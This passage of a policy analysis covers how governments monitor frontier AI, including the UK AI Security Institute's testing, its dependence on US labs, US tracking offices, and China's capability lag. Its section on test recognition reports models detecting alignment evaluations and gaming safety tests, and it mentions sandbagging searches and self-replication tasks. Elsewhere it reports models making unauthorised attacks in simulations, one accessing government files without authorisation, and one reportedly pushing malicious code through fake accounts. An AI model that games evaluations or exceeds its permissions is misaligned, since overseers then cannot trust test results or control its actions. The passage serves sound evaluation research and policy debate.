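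Remler also writes that CSET's procurement data reveal "increasing adoption" of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. But Probasco and colleagues say the tenders they studied cannot show whether the PLA adopted any of the systems or how well they worked. Remler's other term in the same passage, "experimenting", fits the evidence better.

Chinese officers and defence scholars have described many of the same difficulties. A 2024 CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles found complaints that the PLA lacked good data, could not test AI adequately and did not yet have systems that commanders could trust in combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) likewise identifies integrating AI into military operations as the key to the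 PLA's goals.

The writers may have exaggerated these problems to win money for their own research, but some of the PLA's contracts support the complaints about testing. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to build an environment for checking AI systems and software for measuring their uncertainty. Tsinghua University won another for software that generates virtual targets, which may help the PLA find weaknesses in drones' targeting.

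Despite these complaints, the PLA may adopt AI systems before they are reliable. Probasco and colleagues note that it sees AI as a way to make up for officers whose judgment it doubts. A military that distrusts its officers could adopt a decision system sooner than one that trusts them, even if its system is no better.

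## How Britain's AI Security Institute sees allied and domestic labs

Analysts who study the PLA work from documents that Chinese officials can take offline. UK AISI has much better evidence about American models, because their developers let it run its own tests, often before release. But like the panels that visited Japanese laboratories, it depends on its hosts for access. In September 2026, Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, and the White House asked two companies to hold back their next models.

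### Origin, budget and agreements

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs AISI, told it to focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

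AISI is not a regulator, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that it can't approve or ban a model. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark, answering a question about giving it statutory powers, wrote that regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Companies therefore take part by choice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all have agreements with AISI. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the nearest thing Britain has to a domestic frontier lab, but an American company owns it.

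DSIT gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year for the four years to 2029–30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money is spread over the same four years, it raises the yearly budget by half. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models.

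### What testing before release adds

Companies give AISI remote access to a checkpoint, a version of a model saved during development. Sometimes they switch off safeguards that the public version will have, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for CAISI. AISI also says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches.

The main benefit is time, since AISI already had results on Anthropic's Mythos Preview when the company announced the model in April 2026. About a week later, the UK government used those results in an open letter warning business leaders about cyberattacks. The tests also help companies find vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several that AISI found.

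An early test can miss later improvements. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes how AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on its 32-step network attack. The earlier version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and the later one, which Anthropic gave to its partners, in six. Chance could explain that difference, but the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier one had never managed.

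Good tests also take longer to build than models take to solve them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to solve it, and that a model solved the test the first time AISI used it. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Once a model solves the hardest available test, testers know only that its ability is at least that high.

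### What the trend report found

Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly with government and the companies. It then published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines two years of tests.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks solved | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
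| Length of cyber task a model can complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour by mid-2025 |
| Simplified tasks involved in a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to get around a model's safeguards on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

Models also beat human experts by up to 60 percent in relative terms on open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38 percent, so the best model scored about 61 percent.

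AISI's estimate of how fast cyber ability was growing soon went out of date. In November 2025 it calculated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well. The government's April letter gave the doubling time as four months. Rounding down from 4.7 raised the implied yearly growth by about a third, to eightfold.

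AISI had warned that its report was not a forecast. Its scores were probably also too low. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the agent program around a leading model raised the model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points.

### The view of Chinese models

AISI has announced no similar agreement with a Chinese developer, so it usually can't test a Chinese model until it is released. That is why AISI's first assessment of Kimi K3 rested on so few tests.

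| | American models under agreement | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| When testing can start | Before release, if the company agrees | When the developer publishes the parameters |
| Where the model runs | On the company's servers | On the testers' own machines |
| Safeguards | The company decides whether to switch them off | Testers can remove them |
| Further training by testers | Often impossible | Possible |
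| Unreleased models | Testers see some | Testers see almost none |
| Who can end access | The company or the US government | Nobody, once testers have a copy |

AISI sees American models earlier but can examine Chinese ones more freely. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach, but AISI often can't do it, and lists this as one reason it may underestimate the best models. A comparison could therefore understate the American lead even if AISI ran the same tests on both models.

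### Unreleased models and the true gap

Most published estimates of China's lag compare release dates, but companies finish models before they release them. If American companies hold a model back for *a* months and Chinese companies for *c* months, then

true lag = public lag + a − c

Suppose the public lag is six months. With invented delays, the true lag could be much longer or much shorter:

| American delay (months) | Chinese delay (months) | True lag (months) |
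|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |

AISI can estimate the American delay for the models it receives, but it may know little about models that a company keeps for its own research, since the published accounts of AISI's agreements describe access before deployment. Outsiders have hardly any evidence about the Chinese delay. Chinese companies may publish quickly because they want customers and attention.

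It is also unclear what should count as a release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only for approved American organisations, so a comparison of the best models known to exist would include it, but one limited to models that anyone can use would not. Defenders of ordinary networks need to know the lag between models that attackers can get. A government deciding how fast its own laboratories should move needs to know the lag between the best models that laboratories have internally, which is much harder to estimate.

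AISI's publications give other analysts only part of the information they lack. The trend report does not name models or companies. In December 2026 AISI published results for a model code-named DERWENT without disclosing its developer, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) notes. Readers cannot compare DERWENT with the best Chinese models, although AISI may be able to.

### When models recognise a test

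AISI also tests alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. For example, models increasingly recognise tests. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

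The result makes good behaviour in tests much weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, although a model that considers whether it is in a test may not believe that it is, and one that does believe it may behave no differently. If a model never misbehaves in 500 runs, and all of them reflect ordinary use, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.6 percent. If testers trust only the 4 percent of runs in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test, they have 20 runs, and the true rate could be as high as 14 percent. Even those 20 may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

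According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Repeating the same test would not settle the question, since the models would behave well in it under either explanation.

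Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers found that models often gave invalid reasons for concluding a situation was simulated. They advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model described the setting as a simulation.

Making tests more realistic helps only if the model can't tell they are tests. AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still named AISI and identified one of its human operators.

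A model that recognises a test may still try just as hard, so recognition need not affect a measurement of its ability, but the danger is that it deliberately does badly. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about whether to underperform on purpose, though the search could have missed a model that hid its intention.

International comparisons of safety are more vulnerable, because models that recognise a test can game it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, which found that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent on the same measure. Earlier comparisons may therefore have overstated how safe American models were relative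 to Chinese ones. Chinese models could now appear to become safer because they recognise tests more often.

### Does AISI depend on the companies it tests?

The access that AISI built over three years proved easy to interrupt. When the US government placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export control in June 2026, it barred all foreigners from using them, including cyber defenders in partner countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government lifted the ban less than three weeks later. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before their release.

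In September AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that AISI had recently published an account of alarming behaviour by Mythos 5 in one of its tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, which counts against reading the timing as retaliation. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an official who called this existing policy. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. By 11 October the White House had reversed the request,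 according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

*Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's access as a "system of patronage" that relied on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps of the US government. An assessor that depends on goodwill has reason to avoid offending the companies, which can choose which version of a model to share and how long to allow for testing. Several of AISI's senior staff used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The British government is also accepting up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for a national biosecurity programme, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

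Still, AISI has published results unwelcome to its hosts. On 28 September, days after the White House request became public, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute may have softened or withheld other findings without outsiders being able to tell. On the public evidence, though, dependence has damaged its access more than its willingness to report what it finds.

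A law requiring companies to submit models for testing would help if a company refused for commercial reasons. It would help much less against an order from Washington, and a company could respond to the law by not offering the model in Britain. Good technical work may protect access better, because developers want to know about flaws before attackers find them, but it did not secure access to Mythos 5.1. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

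### Why governments track allied developers

Dependence is therefore a reason to watch allies as well as rivals. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, says the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if Britain lost access to new models. Such an assessment has to cover possible replacements as well as American policy, which no model test can measure.

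Mistral, a French company that publishes the parameters of many of its models, is an obvious candidate. To judge whether it could replace an American supplier, a British or German official would need to know:

- how far its models trail the American frontier on the work that the country needs done
- whether it has enough chips to serve many new customers, and who could cut off the supply
- who owns the company and the data centres it uses

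Open weights make the first question fairly easy to answer, since officials can test the models without asking Mistral and can keep using a downloaded copy whatever happens later. But open weights don't remove the dependence on American chips. The US government has its own reason to follow Mistral, because an export control on American models achieves less if a similar model is free to download from a French company.

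Countries are also exposed to risks from their allies' models. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, a danger Australia could not have learned about by monitoring China. Australia's AI institute had agreed in May to share research with AISI, which has similar links with France and Germany. Since December 2025 AISI has also coordinated a ten-member network on methods for testing AI, which includes the United States and the European Union (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

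Shared methods gave the members no warning of the June ban. At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates from national AI institutes asked that the US government inform them earlier if it took such steps again. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that the head of South Korea's institute feared American and Chinese controls would leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

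The European Commission objected that the ban should not discriminate against partners. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, describes how the episode showed allies that Washington could cut off frontier models instantly. That risk is the best argument for an independent European foresight office, which could track American policy, chips and the progress of European developers, and would have its own evidence when Washington's interests differed from Europe's. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, a legal power that AISI lacks. But the act covers models on the European market, so it would not help with a model offered only to Americans. Europe would also have to compete with AISI and the companies for a small group of specialists.

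The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs an AI Policy Observatory that records national policies and investment more than capability. A British official could use it to compare French and German AI strategies or track investment, but would have to test Mistral's models to find out whether they could do the same work as American ones.

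## US bodies set up or proposed to track foreign AI

The US government already has much of the access that Britain fears losing, but it splits the work of tracking foreign AI among several small offices. Most have no basis in law, so the officials who created them, or their successors, can close or redirect them. In 2026 think tanks and members of Congress proposed stronger versions. The table compares the main designs.

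| Design | Main task | Sources of information | Staff and money | Reports | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test American and foreign models | Voluntary agreements with companies; downloaded models | 20–30 staff; about $10 million a year | No fixed schedule | Commerce Department, which also runs export controls |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Forecast advanced AI and assess rivals' plans | Pentagon offices | None of its own | One, due January 2027 | Led by two of the Pentagon's most senior officials |
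| Proposed Pentagon cell | Follow Chinese military and intelligence AI | Secret intelligence | Not specified | At least yearly, classified | The office that brings AI into military use |
| Proposed frontier analysis unit | Follow competition between the US and its rivals | Confidential company reports; intelligence | Part of a CAISI with $50–100 million a year | Quarterly, with a classified annex | CAISI |
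| Proposed rapid assessments | Judge the risks of new Chinese models | Mainly the models themselves | Not specified | Within 72 hours of a release | Commerce Department |

### CAISI's tasks and resources

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave CAISI six broad tasks, including making voluntary agreements with American developers, testing models for security risks, and assessing how capable foreign systems were and who was adopting them. President Trump's AI Action Plan then added more tasks. The America First Policy Institute lists 15, including checking Chinese models for political bias and helping other agencies collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

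In March 2026 the institute put CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 people, or about one for each of the 21 tasks. It put CAISI's total funding since 2024 at $30 million, with no regular annual appropriation. Canada had committed $36 million to its AI institute and Singapore $39 million. Hiring is also difficult, because most federal technical staff can't earn more than $195,200 a year, while the institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000.

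CAISI's tasks mix measurement with promotion. Lutnick also told it to represent American interests abroad and to oppose unnecessary foreign regulation. The America First Policy Institute has proposed making it a "front door" for companies that want the government's help, for example with deregulation. An office would find it hard to publish an unwelcome result about a company whose models it tests if it also depends on that company for access and argues on its behalf.

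The State Department has a lesser-known counterpart, the Bureau of Emerging Threats, created in a 2025 reorganisation. Its job is to anticipate how adversaries will use AI and other technologies as weapons, and it works closely with the department's own intelligence bureau. The institute estimates that the bureau has less than the $20.8 million and 80 staff the department once requested for its predecessor. Congress has not authorised the bureau by law either.

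### The Pentagon's committee and a proposed analytical cell

Congress created one such body by law, the AI Futures Steering Committee. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 required the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI. It must also assess how rivals' AI and military doctrine may develop, including any pursuit of AGI, and propose defences.

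The 13 committee members named in the law include the deputy heads of five armed services and four under secretaries. They could act on a warning at once, which a research office can't. But they compete for money, and the missile estimates of 1960 showed how a service's forecasts can shift to suit its budget interests. The law doesn't require the committee to include anyone from outside the defence establishment.

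In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the law gives the committee no dedicated staff or budget. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. They worry that busy members will leave the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress and avoids the hard disagreements.

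As of 30 June 2026, no public material showed whether the committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it missed the April deadline. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing within 60 days. The report will be the clearest test, because the law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part. After that, the committee is not required to produce anything else before it expires at the end of 2027, so even if it works well it will not be a permanent observatory.

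Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed amending the 2027 defence bill to create a permanent analytical cell in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The cell would continuously track Chinese progress towards AGI and military AI, and would receive secret reports from the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It would keep a classified database of Chinese programmes, including their key people, suppliers and expected dates, and write a classified assessment at least once a year.

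This design would help most with questions that procurement records don't answer. A tender can show that a Chinese unit wanted an AI system, but an intercepted message or a human source might reveal whether the system arrived and worked. A yearly report is reasonable for military programmes that take years, but it would be much too slow for comparing models, since a lead of six to eight months could disappear between two editions.

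Harrigan's staffing rules address the shortage of expertise. At least half of the technical staff working on AGI would need graduate-level training in AI or equivalent experience, and an exchange programme would send staff to AI laboratories and companies for at least 90 days. The exchanges would keep staff members' knowledge current, but might make them reluctant to contradict a future employer. The cell would also judge whether export controls were working and recommend changes to them, so its analysts would have to report whether controls they had recommended had failed.

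Public sources do not make clear whether the House adopted the amendment. Basumallik and colleagues noted in July that drafts of the 2027 bill had provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities, but these may not have included Harrigan's cell. In November the Pentagon gave the office that would have housed the cell a new name, the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes continued unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

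Even a law creating the cell would not guarantee that it had analysts. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office chosen in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

### Proposals for faster reports

The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to have a "frontier analysis unit" that would send a quarterly report to the national security adviser, the director of national intelligence, cabinet secretaries and leaders in Congress. American companies could send the unit confidential reports on where AI is heading. The unit would also advise the intelligence agencies on what to collect about foreign developers.

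Confidential reports from companies could help the unit assess unreleased models, which most public estimates of China's lag leave out. The reports would also give companies a private way to influence the unit's estimate. A developer that wants tighter chip controls benefits if officials think China is close behind, and readers of the quarterly report could not check what the company had told the unit. The unit could reduce this risk by marking every judgment that relies on a company's claims and by testing the models itself when it can.

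The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Some dangers have little to do with how far Chinese systems lag behind American ones. CNAS cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

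CAISI has never published a full assessment in close to three days. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 took 31 days, and it spent a week with UK AISI on a narrow assessment of Kimi K3. Three days might be enough to run automated tests and look for a few known dangers. The department would also have to decide what counts as a release. Moonshot published K3's parameters 11 days after launching the model, so a three-day deadline counted from the launch would have forced testers to send their questions to Moonshot's own servers. A short first assessment, followed by a full one on a stated date, would be more realistic.

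The House committees' November 2026 report on Chinese models dealt more with where those models were running. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Another group, headed "Know What Is Running", concerns tracking. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, so even its users may not know where it came from.

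This is a useful addition to an observatory's work, because the danger from a foreign model depends partly on who has installed it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies the committees examined used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A flaw in one of those systems would do less harm than the same flaw in software that controls a power station.

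In the foreword to the committees' report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen draw a comparison with Huawei's network equipment, which the House intelligence committee warned about in 2012. Small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A new monitoring office would not have solved this problem by itself, because the government had known about the danger for years before it acted.

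### The closures of 2025

The Trump administration closed some existing offices while other people were proposing new ones. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. His memo reassigned all the staff and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025).

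The office had existed since 1973 and gave the defense secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including trends and each side's advantages and weaknesses (CNAS, 2025). CNAS called for the government to revisit the decision urgently. Estimating an AI capability lag is a small net assessment because it requires equally good evidence about both countries, so an office that studies only China can't do it.

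Cost is unlikely to have been the main reason for closing the office. It had about a dozen staff and a budget of $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*. The office could fairly be criticized for its secrecy, however, because outsiders had little chance to check how good its assessments were. The Times report, reprinted as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), calls the office "sometimes opaque".

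The Pentagon's chief spokesman immediately said that the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*). It is unclear whether it did so. *Office of Net Assessment*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the closure as temporary and says the restored office has a smaller budget. But in August 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) still placed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in its list of key officials. Both could be right if the office has returned without its former directorship.

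The intelligence agencies also lost their long-range futures group, which had written public reports on global trends. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office still exists, but GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a May 2025 order from Hegseth led to large cuts in its civilian staff, including the officers who assessed individual weapons. The office's tests of American weapons matter here because a comparison with China also needs reliable evidence on whether American AI systems work.

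### Who decides what CAISI publishes

CAISI has survived, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about both departures and the results that CAISI no longer published, and asked for answers by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

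Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models had stopped covering propaganda and censorship. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to research these subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which left officials free to publish nothing. Khanna also asked why the administration had, according to press reports, blocked CAISI from releasing model assessments.

He used the Kimi K3 results selectively to show the danger of leaving CAISI without a director. He quoted CAISI and UK AISI's finding that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, but left out the finding that it was far behind the leading American models at carrying them out. Lutnick had been selective in the opposite direction in September 2025, when he used CAISI's mixed results on DeepSeek to announce American dominance. CAISI had published both reports, so anyone could check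 the politicians' claims against the scores.

By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

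None of this proves that anyone changed a finding. Some work may have become secret for good reason, since a test that shows how to attack real software can help attackers. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* notes that a June executive order called for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. Testing also seems to have continued, since the House committees cite a finding by CAISI's parent agency that a Zhipu model was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far. But if an official did soften a result, outsiders would now be less likely to notice.

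There are good reasons for CAISI to work closely with the White House, since an independent office is of little use if nobody consults it. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that CAISI's predecessor should report directly to national security decision-makers. It feared that without clear demand from the White House, the staff would spend their time on general guidelines. Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

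The administration has gone further than IFP proposed by putting its intelligence chief in charge of promoting AI. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff and is meant to keep America ahead in AI. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority. Clayton now oversees the agencies that estimate China's progress and also leads a policy whose success those estimates help to measure.

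### How a lead in months enters the debate on slowing down

Estimates of China's lag have become politically important partly because they seem to show how much time the United States can spend on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if democracies slow AI development by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, to give developers more room to slow down.

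His argument can be written as a simple calculation. Suppose both countries normally progress at the same speed. If American developers slow to a fraction *s* of that speed and Chinese developers to a fraction *c*, then a lead of *L* months lasts

T = L ÷ (c − s) months

as long as c is larger than s. The table assumes that American developers work at half speed.

| Estimated lead | Time until China catches up if it keeps its speed | Time if it slows by a quarter |
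|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

The first and last leads are Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates from spring 2026, which differ largely because the two organisations define a lag differently. An official who used the longer estimate would think a half-speed policy was safe for twice as long as one who used the shorter estimate.

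How much China depends on American work matters just as much. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help. If so, an American slowdown would slow them down too, because they would have less to copy. But nobody has measured how much of their progress comes from American models, so a government could not safely plan on that happening.

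The seven-month lag that Mahmood gave Congress in April 2026 was Epoch AI's average since 2023. A six-month pause would fit within that average, but it would have outlasted the lead at its shortest, which was four months. Anyone planning a pause needs an estimate of the current lead and a cautious lower limit.

The same estimate can also support opposite policies. David Sacks estimated the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". He treated the lead as a margin the United States had to protect, whereas Amodei treats it as time developers could use to make AI safer.

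Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, replies that no lead may ever be judged sufficient. Qian thinks the people in Washington who could not name a sufficient lead worry less about test results than about six other supposed Chinese advantages. Three are inputs (talent, electricity and data), and three concern how China sells, shares and uses AI.

Qian considers the inputs poor evidence that China could overtake the United States during a slowdown:

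- **Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its developers lack the advanced chips to turn more power into computing.
- **Data.** Chinese and American laboratories train largely on the same internet, where only about 1.1 percent of the content is in Chinese.

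The evidence on talent is less one-sided than Qian's figure suggests. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them are staying there to work. Qian's figure covers people who had already left China, so American laboratories could keep those researchers and still attract fewer new ones.

Officials also have good reasons to want a larger lead as a margin for error, because public tests miss unreleased models and China's lag in cyber tasks can be shorter than its overall lag. But these uncertainties don't explain why nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. Officials could answer Qian by stating in advance how large a lead they would need before accepting, say, a three-month delay. If they raised the figure whenever the lead approached it, Qian's explanation would look right.

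### Remedies and their costs

One practice that could protect an assessment from political pressure is recording dissent, as national intelligence estimates do. Section 1535 does not require this, so the Steering Committee's report could present a compromise among 13 officials as a shared view. But dissents are useful only if readers can tell which to take seriously. The Army's good objection to the August 1960 missile estimate was one of 36 dissenting footnotes. Requiring dissenters to give their own numbers and evidence would help, although it would make reports longer and slower to write.

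Testers can also choose their tests before they see the results, as CAISI did for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI could make this more convincing by giving an outside auditor a sealed list of the tests, their weights and the rule for calculating the lag. If a minister later asked for a more flattering combination, there would then be evidence of the change. The main drawback is that tests soon become too easy. Whenever CAISI changed them, it would have to run the old and new tests side by side, which would be expensive for an office with $10 million a year.

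Scored forecasts would show whether an office regularly exaggerated or underestimated foreign progress. CAISI might give a probability that a Chinese open-weight model will match Mythos Preview by March 2027, then publish its Brier score. But it would take years of forecasts to learn much. An office that makes 20 independent forecasts a year and is right 70 percent of the time on average would usually get between 10 and 18 right, so one good or bad year would be weak evidence of its skill. Analysts could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. And if a forecast led the government to tighten export controls, the controls might prevent the advance and make a good forecast look wrong.

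None of these practices can stop an administration from dismissing the director or withholding the report. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise CAISI in law, partly to protect it from political turnover, and wants the law to bar it from diversity work. The institute worries mainly about future administrations, but the dismissal in April 2026 came under the current one. A law requiring officials to release an unclassified version of the report by a fixed date would give more direct protection. Officials could still comply by publishing a few vague pages, and a detailed report might help Chinese developers prepare for the next test.
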